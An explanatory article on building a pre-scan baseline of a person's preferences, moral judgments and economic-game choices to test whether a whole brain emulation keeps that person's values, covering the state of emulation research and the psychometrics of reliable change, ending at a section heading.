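# Recording a person's preferences, moral judgments and game choices before a brain scan, to check the values of an emulation

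## What a pre-scan value baseline is and who has proposed one

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one person's brain, built from a scan and meant to reproduce that person's mind and behaviour. Nobody has made one of a human being. If someone does, one question will be whether the emulation still cares about the same things as the original, the person whose brain was scanned. One way to check is to have the original complete a battery of choices, games and questionnaires before the scan. The recorded answers are the baseline. Once the emulation is running, it takes the same battery, and an examiner compares the two sets of answers.

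### From a brain to a running model

In their 2008 roadmap for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom use "emulation", a term from computer science, for a model that mimics the internal causal workings of a system, and "simulation" for one that mimics only the outward results. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the language model would most likely make something up, while a true emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing. Similarly, a program fitted to a person's baseline answers could reproduce them and have nothing else in common with that person, so the builders of an emulation must not use the baseline to tune it.

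Building an emulation takes three steps, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scanning, translation and simulation. To scan an animal's brain in enough detail today, technicians chemically preserve the dead tissue, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each section, typically with an electron microscope. Software then aligns the images and traces every neuron and its synapses (the connections between neurons), and people correct the tracing. Modellers turn the resulting map into equations for how each cell responds to its inputs. A computer runs the equations, with a robotic or virtual body to supply sensations and carry out movements.

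Zanichelli and colleagues call the mapping "inherently destructive". In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) regard microscopy of this kind as the most foreseeable route to a human emulation. The original person will therefore not be available for testing after the scan, and any question they were not asked beforehand will stay unanswered. Sandberg and Bostrom discuss non-destructive scanning in an appendix. If it ever worked, the original and the emulation could take the same tests in the same week, which would remove much of the difficulty.

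The law also limits when a baseline can be recorded. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed 22 people who work on preserving the dead in the hope of later revival. They note that even under what the field calls ideal conditions, preservation starts only after a declaration of legal death. People in the last weeks of an illness may be exhausted, sedated or frightened, so a useful baseline should probably be recorded well before then.

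### Where the technology stands in late 2026

The most advanced work is still on insects and fish larvae. Zanichelli and colleagues report that by September 2025 researchers had several complete wiring maps, or connectomes, of adult fruit flies and were correcting maps of whole larval zebrafish brains. But no method had recorded individual electrical spikes from more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, and the field had no standard criteria for judging an emulation. *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), the December newsletter of the nonprofit Carboncopies Foundation, said there was "no validated working model of any brain", even among animals with a few hundred neurons.

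In March 2026 a video from the company Eon Systems showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to groom off dust, and then eating. Millions of people saw posts describing it as an uploaded fly. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The brain model has about 140,000 neurons and roughly 50 million synapses, and it exchanges signals with a simulated body every 15 milliseconds. The walking comes from controllers that engineers trained to imitate real flies. A handful of the brain model's output neurons steer those controllers, and the team set the strength of each neuron's influence by hand. Eon Systems cautions against treating the result as proof that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* goes further, objecting that a body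 with so much skill built in would make even the output of a random generator look like fly behaviour.

A second round of demonstrations followed in September, after the release of a male fly's connectome that includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined several of them and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Making an intact connectome run the full loop from sensation to movement is still a research problem. The new map covers over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. A human brain has roughly 500,000 times as many.

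Some projects with similar names have different aims. In November 2026 Stanford announced a "digital twin" of the human brain. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes the plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging, gathered from roughly 100 people over five years. The scanners do not resolve individual neurons. The model would not be a copy of one person's brain, and there is no original whose values it is supposed to keep.

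### Why values need a check of their own

Eon lists internal state, hormones and learning as largely missing from its fly model, and these bear directly on values. A living fly responds to sugar differently when it is hungry than when it is full, and arousal, mating state and recent experience also change how it responds to the same sensation. A model can reproduce tasting and eating correctly and still contain nothing that corresponds to hunger.

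Zanichelli and colleagues point out that most current brain models, not just Eon's, leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that adjusts how whole circuits respond. Mineault describes the guesswork in the brain model that Eon used. A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay, so the modellers gave every neuron the same properties and multiplied every connection by a single constant found by trial and error. If a person's patience or kindness depends partly on settings like these, a scan could capture the wiring perfectly and still miss those traits. Nobody knows yet whether it would, because nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

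An emulation could plausibly remember, reason and speak like the original but want different things. One kind of copying fault, a cognitive error, changes how well the emulation perceives, remembers or reasons. Linssen and Koene give the example of tracing software that misses synapses, which could erase memories and leave the emulation with a kind of amnesia for its earlier life.

A motivational error is a copying fault that changes what the emulation wants, or how strongly. For example, if a woman gave a tenth of her income to famine relief every year, her emulation might remember the donations and explain the arguments for them as fluently as she did, but not donate when it next had the chance. Tests of memory and reasoning would not detect this error.

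A motivational error and a memory error can lead to the same behavior. An emulation that has forgotten why its original distrusted a cousin may lend him money, even though it is as cautious in general as the original was. A changed choice is a reason to suspect a motivational error, but cognitive tests are also needed to rule out memory loss.

### What has been proposed

Sandberg and Bostrom defined levels of success in brain emulation, from a parts list of the brain up to the survival of personal identity. At the fifth level, "individual brain emulation", the model's activity has to resemble that of the original brain more than that of any other brain, and the emulation keeps most of the original's memories and skills. Values are not listed. They arguably fall under the "correct internal and behaviour responses" that the same level requires, but that leaves open how to check them. The resemblance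 standard is also lenient, because an emulation could be more like its original than like anybody else and still have changed a great deal.

One level up, the roadmap mentions a personalised Turing test, in which people who knew the original try to tell whether responses come from that person or from the emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom do not examine this level. It would be a weak test of values, since friends know a person's stories and turns of phrase much better than they know what sum the person would accept today instead of $100 next year. The roadmap's one-page chapter on validation concerns engineering and includes no psychological tests. It recommends comparing models built at different levels of detail and trying out reconstruction software on artificial brain data where the right answer is known.

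Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) discusses testing motives, but to determine which emulations could be trusted in an economy full of copies. All copies made from one saved state start out with the same motives, so exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and inspection of their running software could give a clear picture of their loyalties. Shulman expected values to drift apart as copies had different experiences, and suggested that copies might consent to deletion after a limited time to prevent this. He also wanted the earliest emulations to be carefully selected and tested. He did not describe comparing an emulation with the biological person it came from, and an emulation could pass all his tests for reliability while being quite unlike that person.

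Linssen and Koene, both of the Carboncopies Foundation, come closest to proposing a baseline. They define fidelity as how closely the emulation's characteristics correspond to those of the real person, and they propose to measure it with a profile of scores across a battery of standardised tests. The emulation's scores should match the original's, whether high or low, so a faithful emulation of a dyslexic person should be dyslexic too. The same logic applies to values, so an emulation of an impatient or stingy person should be impatient or stingy.

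Their examples, however, are mostly cognitive, such as mazes, mental rotation, several memory tasks, vocabulary, storytelling, and the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. They also suggest quizzing the emulation on specific personal memories and on the original person's field of expertise. They give social cognition and "prosocial behavior" one sentence and name no test. They give more detail on questionnaires about mystical experience and spiritual transformation than on generosity.

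Linssen and Koene write that no agreed battery of tests exists, and that even a comprehensive one would be "necessary, but not sufficient" for judging fidelity. They expect that leaving a biological body behind would itself change a person's personality, needs, desires and goals, so they see a case for giving the first tests directly after the upload. That expectation is reasonable but rests on no data, since no one has been uploaded. If it is right, value tests will be harder to interpret, because a difference from the baseline might come from faulty copying or from an understandable response to having no body.

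The Carboncopies Foundation itself raises a more basic objection. In its critique of the fly demonstration, it argues that outward behaviour cannot distinguish an emulation from a lookup table, and that validation has to compare internal activity with that of the living brain. This seems correct as a test of whether something is an emulation at all. It is of little help in checking values at present because, as Linssen and Koene concede, nobody can yet in general decode what patterns of spikes mean. An examiner cannot tell from a recording of a person's neurons how generous she is, so what she does and says is still the best evidence of her values.

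Elsewhere, values come up only in passing or not at all. The foundation's critique lists "emotional valence" among the things that matter in an emulation, and Eon Systems wrote in March 2026 that it was drafting a framework for specifying fidelity. Zanichelli and colleagues explicitly leave out the preservation of personality. McKenzie and colleagues asked practitioners what would convince them that a preserved brain still held the information behind identity and most long-term memories. Of the 21 who answered, 17 chose traceable connections between neurons, nine chose molecular maps and nine chose electrical measurements, all of which are facts about tissue. Four said that no such marker would convince them. Martine Rothblatt's Terasem experiment starts from a person's stored records, not a scan. Anyone who wants a value battery today has to assemble it from measures that psychologists and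 economists built for other purposes.

### What people say, what they choose, and how steady both are

Those measures record what a person wants in two ways. A stated preference is what she says she wants or values, such as when she ticks "very important" beside "helping others". A revealed preference is what her choices imply, such as when she has $50 to split with a stranger and hands over $20. The two often disagree in ordinary people. Collecting both is even more useful for checking an emulation, because it remembers what the original used to say about herself. The emulation of the famine-relief donor could fill in a questionnaire from its memory of having been generous, score just as she did, and then keep the whole $50. Choices are harder to reproduce from memory, although an emulation that recalls how it split the money last time could do the same again.

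Living people do not give the same answers twice either, and a baseline is useful only where their answers are reasonably close. Linssen and Koene ask that every test be reliable, meaning that its results hold steady across occasions, examiners and versions of the form. The usual measure of steadiness over time is the test-retest correlation. A few hundred people take a test, then take it again some weeks later. The correlation is close to 1 if people who scored high the first time score correspondingly high the second time and low scorers stay low, and 0 if the first score does not help predict the second. If a measure's correlation is near 0, the original person might have departed from the baseline on another day just as the emulation did. Even a high correlation does not rule out a change that everyone shares, because it would still be 1 if everyone became more patient by the same amount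 between the two tests.

The main candidates for a value battery are:

- choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, which measure patience
- choices between a sure amount and a gamble, which measure willingness to take risks
- economic games in which players divide money or entrust it to one another, for generosity, fairness and trust
- sacrificial dilemmas, stories in which harming one person would save several others, for moral judgment
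- questionnaires on how much a person cares about such things as tradition, security or the welfare of others
- records from everyday life, such as donations and spending

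## Deciding how large a difference counts as a change

Suppose the woman who gave to famine relief splits $50 with a stranger in several sessions before her scan. She gives $20 on average, and her gifts typically differ from that by about $2. Her emulation then gives $27. That difference is too large to attribute to her usual variation, so the emulation has probably changed. But $27 is still closer to her average than to most people's if other people's gifts range from nothing to the full $50. Now suppose instead that everyone averages between $24 and $26, and that each person's gifts vary by about $5 from day to day. An emulation that gives $27 would then be within the original's normal range, and within everyone else's too.

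An examiner has to check both whether the emulation's scores fall within the original's own scatter and whether they match the original's scores better than other people's. The first check depends on the standard error of measurement, the typical scatter of one person's scores around their own average. The second depends on the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. Psychologists mostly want to rank people, so they usually report the intraclass correlation or the closely related test-retest correlation. Anyone assembling a value battery from their measures has to work out the standard error as well.

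### From a correlation to a threshold

The conversion takes one line:

standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − r)

SD is the standard deviation of scores in the population, roughly how far a typical person's score lies from the average, and r is the test-retest correlation. The standard error is zero when r is 1 and equals SD when r is 0. *From population norms to personalized trajectories* (2026), a study that forecasts memory decline in older people, uses this formula to estimate how much attention, fatigue and testing conditions change a score when memory itself has not changed.

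A comparison of two sessions contains the scatter of both. Independent errors add up as squares, so the typical gap between two sessions is √2 times the standard error even if nothing has changed. With bell-shaped scatter, 95 per cent of such gaps are smaller than 1.96 times that figure, which gives the usual threshold for a reliable change:

reliable change = 1.96 × √2 × standard error of measurement

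or about 2.77 standard errors. *Significant individual change should be used as a lower bound*, a paper on patients' reports of their own health, credits the current form of this index to Jacobson and Truax in 1991. It also gives looser cut-offs for people who can live with more false alarms. Replacing 1.96 with 1.65 would wrongly flag ten per cent of unchanged people instead of five, and a value of about 1 would flag 32 per cent.

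The table applies both formulas to four correlations researchers have found for measures of patience, risk-taking and behaviour in economic games. The last column is calculated for a perfect emulation, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

| Test-retest correlation | Standard error (population SDs) | Smallest shift that one session on each side can flag (population SDs) | How often a perfect emulation scores closer to its original than to a random stranger |
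|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0.47 | 1.30 | 73% |
| 0.67 | 0.57 | 1.59 | 67% |
| 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.73 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 0.87 | 2.40 | 55% |

These are large shifts. At a correlation of 0.61, if the original had average patience, the emulation would have to be more patient than about 96 per cent of people before the difference stood out. Scatter can also hide a real change. If a copying fault moved the emulation by exactly 1.73 SDs, a single pair of sessions would miss it half the time. The shift would have to be about 2.5 SDs to be caught four times in five. Failing to flag a difference is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed. Showing that the two are the same requires an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a limit fixed in advance.

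The last column is also discouraging. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and a measure with a correlation of 0.25 does barely better, so only a profile built from many measures could pick the original out of a crowd. The examiner also has to allow for answers that nearly everyone gives. An emulation that always chose the most popular answer would agree with its original fairly often, even if it preserved nothing of that person. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), a study of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, corrects for this by subtracting the average answer to each question before comparing people. It applied this method to 2,058 people who answered the same 49 questions twice, about four weeks apart, and their two sets of answers correlated at 0.61. The examiner should not expect a faithful emulation to match its original more closely than people match themselves,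 so the target on questions like these is about 0.61, not 1.

### The reliability paradox

Some of the best-established tasks in psychology have surprisingly low correlations between one session and the next. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, gave seven of these tasks to groups of students, 154 in all, and repeated them three weeks later. One was the Stroop task, which uses colour words printed in mismatched colours. In the flanker task, students reported which way an arrow pointed while ignoring the symbols around it. Two more tasks required them to hold back a key press, one when a particular letter appeared and the other when a tone sounded. The other three measured how a cue directs attention, whether people take in a large letter or the small letters that compose it, and whether they respond to small numbers faster with the left hand.

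Nearly every effect appeared on average, as it has in many other laboratories. But the intraclass correlations of the main measures ranged from 0 to 0.82, and the highest fell to 0.74 without one unusual student. The correlation for the slowdown that conflicting colours cause in the Stroop task was 0.60 in one group and 0.66 in another. The same students' scores on an impulsiveness questionnaire were steadier, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.91.

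The explanation is in the definition of the intraclass correlation:

intraclass correlation = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + error variance)

Variance is the square of a standard deviation. Hedge and colleagues add a third term to the denominator for shifts that the whole group shares between sessions, such as practice effects. Experimenters prefer tasks on which people react similarly, because an effect is easier to detect when it varies little from person to person. That preference shrinks the numerator. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (Karvelis and Diaconescu, 2025) shows the trade-off in simulated data. Increasing the differences between simulated people raised retest reliability but made the average effect harder to detect.

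Subtraction has a similar effect. In one group's flanker results, reaction times had an intraclass correlation of 0.74 and a standard error of 24 milliseconds when the surrounding arrows agreed with the central one. When the arrows conflicted, the figures were 0.66 and 32 milliseconds. Researchers subtract one time from the other to measure how much the conflict slows people down. The standard error of this difference was 15 milliseconds, so the students were more consistent on it than on either reaction time. Yet its intraclass correlation was 0.40, because the subtraction had also removed the differences in general speed between students.

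### Why a poor ranking task can still serve for one person

Comparing a copy with its original does not require ranking people. In the same group, the flanker cost was worse than the Stroop cost at ranking students (a correlation of 0.40 against 0.60), but it had a smaller standard error (15 milliseconds against 21), so it could reveal smaller changes in one student. With one session each for the original and the copy, the smallest detectable change would be about 42 milliseconds on the flanker task and 58 on the Stroop task.

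Two invented tasks, scored in the same units, show this more clearly. On the first, people's true averages have an SD of 0.2 and session-to-session noise has an SD of 0.5. On the second, both SDs are 1.

| | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| SD of people's true averages | 0.2 | 1 |
| SD of noise, which is the standard error | 0.5 | 1 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Smallest raw change that one session on each side can flag | 1.39 | 2.77 |

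A researcher choosing tasks by their correlations would reject the first, although it can detect a change half the size of the smallest the second can detect. But a change of 1.39 on the first task is nearly seven times the SD of people's true averages, while 2.77 on the second is less than three times. If a faulty copy is merely like some other ordinary person, the first task will hardly ever show it. The first task is useful for faults that push an emulation outside the normal human range. For instance, almost everybody would pull a drowning toddler out of a pond, so a question about it has a correlation near zero, but an emulation that would walk past is clearly faulty. A value battery should probably contain both kinds of task, and its designers should select them by standard error as well as by correlation.

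In *Rethinking the Reliability Paradox*, a 2025 conference talk, the psychologist Haaf argues that the word "paradox" is a mistake. Haaf found that each person's effect was surprisingly stable, even across sessions, once there were enough trials, which contradicts the usual assumption that individuals are inconsistent on these tasks. The correlations are low because people differ so little from one another. Hedge and colleagues had noticed something similar when they tested students twice, three weeks apart. If the students had really changed, the two halves of a single session should have agreed much better than the two sessions did, and for most of the key measures they did not. A low correlation therefore does not prove that the original's behaviour was unsteady.

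### What the proposed remedies would do for a baseline

The simplest remedy is to collect more data. According to the Beckman Institute's *Beckman researchers advance individual measures of inhibitory control to improve assessment precision* (2025), Lee, Smith, Gratton and colleagues had nine people complete tasks like these over 36 sessions. They estimate that clinical-level precision takes about 1,000 trials per person, or roughly an hour of work, compared with the 40 suggested for a standard test. Rey-Mermet, Haaf and colleagues, in *How can we achieve a good measurement of attentional control?*, cite a similar figure of 800 trials per condition, but warn that so much practice can make a task automatic and so change what it measures. This danger is probably greater when measuring values, because someone who has to choose between money now and money later 1,000 times will eventually adopt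 a rule and stop thinking about the money.

Longer questionnaires also improve reliability less than theory predicts. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, set out in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a test with reliability r that is made k times as long should have a reliability of kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r). Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.61 should therefore raise its reliability to 0.76. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026), a survey of 889 datasets, found that longer tests show roughly half the predicted gain, apparently because added questions bring in new subject matter. That finding comes from comparing different tests, so it can't be used to predict exactly how lengthening a particular test would affect its reliability.

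Other remedies are statistical. A hierarchical model estimates everyone's scores together and pulls each noisy individual result towards the group average. Snijder, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks*, found that reliability was poor with traditional methods but good to excellent with hierarchical models on the same data. *Does the reliability of computational models truly improve with hierarchical modeling?* points out that this improvement occurs only where some people's scores are more precise than others'. Donzallaz, Böhm and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the reliability of individual differences for various measurement models*, tried more realistic models on four sets of Stroop data, and reliability improved in only one.

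These models need careful handling when there is one original and one emulation. *Joint Cognitive Models Reveal Sources of Robust Individual Differences in Conflict Processing* (Molloy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model covering both sessions at once treats noise as uncertainty about the correlation instead of letting it lower the correlation. The resulting correlation describes people's underlying tendencies, so it is a poor guide to how far apart two actual sessions will be. An examiner who put it into the formula for the standard error would get a threshold that is too small, and would judge faithful emulations to have changed. The model can also cause the opposite mistake if it moves both the original and the emulation towards the same group average, which makes them look more alike than they are. Hierarchical models of choices between sums of money carry the same risk.

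Much of the evidence about which faults a battery can detect has to come from comparing patients with healthy people, and low reliability also distorts this evidence. Karvelis and Diaconescu show that random error multiplies the standardised difference between two such groups by the square root of the intraclass correlation. If a brain injury lowers generosity by 0.8 SDs and the game has an intraclass correlation of 0.25, researchers will on average observe a difference of 0.4 SDs. They might conclude that the injury has little effect on generosity, when the game's low reliability has halved the standardised difference. Random error does not bias the raw difference in dollars, so dollars are the safer unit for applying results from patients to an emulation.

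### Averaging several sessions

Testing on more occasions reduces the scatter directly. If the original completes k sessions and the emulation completes m, and the examiner compares the two averages, the standard error of the difference is

standard error of measurement × √(1/k + 1/m)

With one session each, the square root is √2, as before. With four each it is about 0.71, which halves the threshold. For a measure with a correlation of 0.61, the smallest shift that the comparison can flag, in population SDs, is:

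| | 1 emulation session | 4 emulation sessions | 10 emulation sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 baseline session | 1.73 | 1.37 | 1.28 |
| 4 baseline sessions | 1.37 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 10 baseline sessions | 1.28 | 0.72 | 0.55 |

The table is symmetrical between sessions before and after the scan, but after a destructive scan an examiner can retest the emulation at any time and can never retest the original. With a single baseline session, the threshold stays above 1.22 SDs however often the emulation takes the test. Each extra session before the scan is therefore worth more than one after it.

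More baseline sessions also reduce the risk of mistaking chance variation for a stable trait. Suppose the original scores two SDs above average for generosity in one session. Part of that score is probably chance, and at a correlation of 0.61 between sessions, the best guess for the next session is only 1.22 SDs above average. A perfect emulation would therefore tend to look 0.78 SDs less generous than its baseline. An average of four sessions has a reliability of 0.86 by the Spearman–Brown formula, so someone whose average was two SDs above the mean for such averages would tend to score less than 0.3 SDs lower when retested.

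All this assumes that the scatter in one session is independent of the scatter in the next. Four sessions on consecutive days of the same low mood give less information than four independent sessions. Kadlec, Walsh and colleagues (2024), in *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, tested more than 250 people on 14 tasks and concluded that stable, trait-like scores may require data from more than one session. Generalisability theory, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also describes, splits error by its source and divides each part by its own number of repeats. Adding questions to one long sitting therefore averages out the quirks of particular questions, but averaging out the quirks of particular days requires testing on more days.

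The comparison is easier than ordinary testing in one respect. People often respond oddly to one particular question, and in most tests this is a problem because their scores then depend on which questions they happen to get. If the original and the emulation answer the same questions, both should give the same odd response. For example, if the original gives generously to every charity except the one that once employed her, the examiner can check whether the emulation does too. This advantage disappears if the examiner changes the questions to stop the emulation from repeating remembered answers.

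### Using the original's own scatter

The formulas so far use a group's standard error, on the assumption that it fits the original. Williams, Martin and Rast (2021), in *Putting the individual into reliability*, tested that assumption on Hedge and colleagues' reaction times from 47 students. On flanker trials where the arrows agreed, the steadiest student's times had an SD of 0.05 seconds and the most erratic student's 0.25. The group average fitted very few students. These SDs measure variation from trial to trial. People may differ less in how much they vary between sessions, but it would be surprising if everyone were equally steady from day to day.

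A threshold based on the group's average variability can be wrong in either direction. If the original was twice as erratic as the average person, it would flag a faithful emulation about 33 per cent of the time instead of 5. If the original was twice as steady, the threshold would be double what it should be and would miss real faults.

Medical laboratories face the same problem when they decide whether a patient's blood test result has changed. *Prediction interval*, a 2024 paper on monitoring patients, gives an invented example with four glucose readings (4.20, 4.23, 4.15 and 4.25 millimoles per litre). It uses the formula for averaged sessions, with k = 4 and m = 1, and a published figure for how much a typical person's glucose varies to predict that the next reading should fall between 3.75 and 4.67. But the four readings vary only about a fifth as much as the published figure suggests.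 A range based on this person's own variation, widened because four readings give only a rough estimate of it, would run from about 4.05 to 4.36. A fifth reading of 4.5 would be a clear change by this narrower range, but not by the published one.

With few baseline sessions, the threshold must be wider because we don't know exactly how much the original varies between sessions. If there is one emulation session, this uncertainty widens the threshold by about 40 per cent with five baseline sessions and about 15 per cent with ten. *A Parametric Empirical Bayes Approach to Personalized Reference Intervals*, a 2025 paper on blood tests, notes that personal limits typically need at least five samples, and proposes combining the individual's variation with the group's. The same approach seems sensible for a baseline, with the original's own record given more weight as it grows.

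The emulation's scatter may differ from the original's. *Including Empirical Prior Information in the Reliable Change Index* gives a version of the threshold that uses a separate standard error for each side of the comparison. A difference in scatter is worth reporting in its own right. Williams and colleagues note that some psychologists treat a person's variability as a trait rather than a nuisance. If the original gave $20 almost every time and the emulation swings between nothing and $40, their behaviour differs even though their averages match.

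### Short and long retest intervals

A person's answers in two sessions can differ because answers vary at random or because the person changed in between, and the longer the gap, the more the person may have changed. An emulation resumes from the state of the original's brain at the scan, so even if the brain was then stored for 40 years, the emulation hasn't lived through them. It has had no time to grow more cautious or lose interest in politics, so the examiner should compare its differences from the baseline with those that living people show between sessions a short time apart.

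Standard errors based on retests after long intervals would set the threshold too high. *From population norms to personalized trajectories* assumes a reliability of 0.70 for its memory tests, based partly on retests six to 24 months apart. Some older people's memories do decline in two years, so the resulting standard error probably counts some real decline as scatter. The same could happen with values. If a measure of patience had a correlation of 0.78 after two weeks and 0.61 after several years, using the later figure would raise the threshold from 1.30 SDs to 1.73, and a copying fault that shifted the emulation by 1.5 SDs would not count as a change.

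The interval between tests can also be too short. When Hedge and colleagues compared odd and even trials within one session of the task with the tone, the students' stopping times correlated at 0.82 to 0.89. Between sessions three weeks apart, they correlated at only 0.36 and 0.49. Part of the difference probably comes from the way the task adjusts its own difficulty, but people also keep the same mood and strategy within a sitting, and on a questionnaire they can remember what they ticked ten minutes earlier. The emulation will take its tests on another day and in very different surroundings, so the baseline for judging it should include the person's day-to-day variation. Kadlec and colleagues spaced six sessions of one memory task at intervals of one to three days, two weeks and four weeks, and similar intervals seem about right for a battery of value tests.

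A person's values may change between the last baseline session and the scan, and a perfect emulation would reproduce those changes. If a man completes the battery two years before he dies, the right comparison is with people retested after two years, or with any drift across his own earlier sessions. Time that the emulation spends running also counts. If he had instead finished the battery three weeks before the scan, and his emulation took it after running for one week, the two records would be four weeks of life apart, however long his brain had been in storage.

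## Measuring patience and willingness to take risks

Patience is one of the easier tastes to express as a number. In a delay discounting task, a person chooses repeatedly between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. The choices show how quickly money loses value for that person as the wait grows. A common version, the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, has 27 choices. *Perceived food palatability, blood glucose level and future discounting*, a study of whether blood sugar affects patience, quotes four of them:

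- $19 now or $25 in 53 days
- $40 now or $55 in 62 days
- $55 now or $75 in 61 days
- $69 now or $85 in 91 days

### From choices to a discount rate

Researchers usually turn the answers into a single number with a hyperbolic formula:

V = A/(1 + kD)

In the formula V = A/(1 + kD), A is the delayed sum, D is the wait in days, and V is what the delayed sum is worth to the person today. The discount rate, k, is higher in less patient people. If a woman's k is 0.006, then $75 in 61 days is worth 75/(1 + 0.006 × 61), or about $55, to her today. She has no reason to prefer either $55 now or $75 in 61 days, so $55 is her indifference point for that sum and wait.

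In each of the first three choices in the list, the two options are equally attractive to someone with a k of about 0.006. In the fourth, they are equally attractive at a k of about 0.0025. Someone who takes the $69 must have a k above 0.0025, and if the same person waits for the $75, their k must be below 0.006. The usual score is the geometric midpoint of these two bounds, here about 0.0039.

The full questionnaire covers nine levels of k, with three choices at each. *Selective impairment and a positive recognition bias of the facial emotion recognition*, a study of patients after anaesthesia, used a nine-question version. One end of the range is a choice between $54 today and $55 in 117 days. These are equally attractive at a k of 0.00016, so only an extremely patient person would wait. The other end is a choice between $11 today and $30 in seven days, which are equally attractive at a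 k of 0.25. Neighbouring levels differ by a factor of about 2.5, so a copying fault that made an emulation 50% more impatient might not change its score.

Some answers can reflect a problem other than impatience, so researchers often discard a questionnaire if fewer than 80 per cent of the choices fit a single discount rate. *Evaluation of delay discounting as a transdiagnostic research domain criteria indicator* describes adding three questions with no wait, such as a choice between $85 today and $55 today, and excluding anyone who took the smaller sum. An emulation that took the $55 would probably have a cognitive error or be inattentive.

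The questionnaire always offers the smaller sum immediately, so it can't separate a person's general patience from an extra preference for immediate money. With a k of 0.01, $50 in 30 days is worth about $38 today, so a man with that rate would take $40 now. If both payments came 180 days later, the $40 would be worth about $14 to him today and the $50 about $16, so he would wait for the $50. An emulation might keep his general patience but lose his extra preference for immediate money, or the reverse. The battery therefore also needs choices in which both payments lie in the future.

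### How many questions are enough

Six questions can be enough to measure a person's patience. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* describes a test in which people choose between $450 now and $900 after a delay, which starts at one day. The delay gets longer each time they choose to wait and shorter each time they take the $450. The test converges on the delay at which the $900 has lost half its value to them. Under the hyperbolic formula, the discount rate k is 1 divided by that delay. Six answers can distinguish 64 discount rates.

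Ahn, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting*, had a computer choose each question to reduce uncertainty about the discount rate k as much as possible, given the answers so far. They tested 58 students on two visits about a month apart, with two rounds per visit. Within a visit, agreement between the two rounds passed 0.9 after six or seven choices. Between visits, it levelled off at about 0.8 after ten choices, although each round continued to 42.

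After the first 10 or 20 questions, asking more on the same day adds little, so the person's time is better used for a session on another day.

When questions are adaptive, the computer may give the original person and the emulation different ones, but the comparison works best when the questions are identical. Researchers could replay the person's exact sequence to the emulation, or add the fixed questionnaire, which takes only a few minutes.

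### How steady patience is

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of test-retest reliability and stability* (Gelino, Schlitzer and colleagues, 2024) pooled 262 measures of discounting from 39 samples. The average test-retest correlation was 0.67 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.62 to 0.72), which means that most people kept roughly the same rank. The measures included probability discounting, in which a sum loses value as it becomes less certain, but reliability was higher for delay discounting. It was also higher for adults, for money than for other goods, and for retests within a month. A baseline of an adult's choices between sooner and later sums of money, repeated within a month, meets all these conditions.

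Gelino and colleagues also found almost no average drift. The mean change between tests was about a twentieth of the standard deviation of individual changes, and they could not distinguish it from zero. Retaking the test does not seem to make people more or less patient, so the examiner does not need to correct for practice. If the emulation is clearly less patient than the baseline, practice does not explain the difference.

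Results over longer intervals vary a good deal. In *Temporal reliability and stability of delay discounting* (2023), Strickland, Gelino and colleagues had 680 people complete the 27-item questionnaire roughly every three months for two years. The correlation between any two rounds was at least 0.78 and averaged 0.83. Kirby's earlier figures, quoted in *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments*, were 0.77 after five weeks and 0.71 after a year.

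Other studies found much less stability. In *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, Meier and Sprenger (2015) offered clients of a Boston tax-help centre 22 choices between $50 later and a smaller sum sooner, and paid a tenth of the clients for one of their choices. Among the 203 people who gave usable answers in two consecutive years, the correlation between years was about 0.5. In *Designing and Validating a Novel Method for Assessing Delay Discounting*, 97 people completed the 27-item questionnaire twice, and their scores correlated at 0.51. *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans* reports correlations of 0.52 to 0.59 for delay discounting.

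The time between tests cannot explain this spread, since the highest figures include retests two years apart. Strickland and colleagues' participants answered the same questions many times, and some may have remembered their answers or settled on a rule. In Boston, changes in income, employment or family did not predict whose choices would change, which suggests that much of the change was random variation. If the test-retest correlation is 0.83, comparing one session before the scan with one session of the emulation can detect a shift as small as 1.14 population standard deviations. If the correlation is 0.5, the shift has to be at least 1.96.

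Teenagers' patience can change as they get older, so an emulation of a teenager should be compared with the original's most recent sessions. *Long-term test-retest reliability of delayed reward discounting in adolescents* (2015) followed 16- and 18-year-olds for two years. Their scores correlated at 0.67 and 0.76, but they also became slightly more patient on average.

### Stress and hunger

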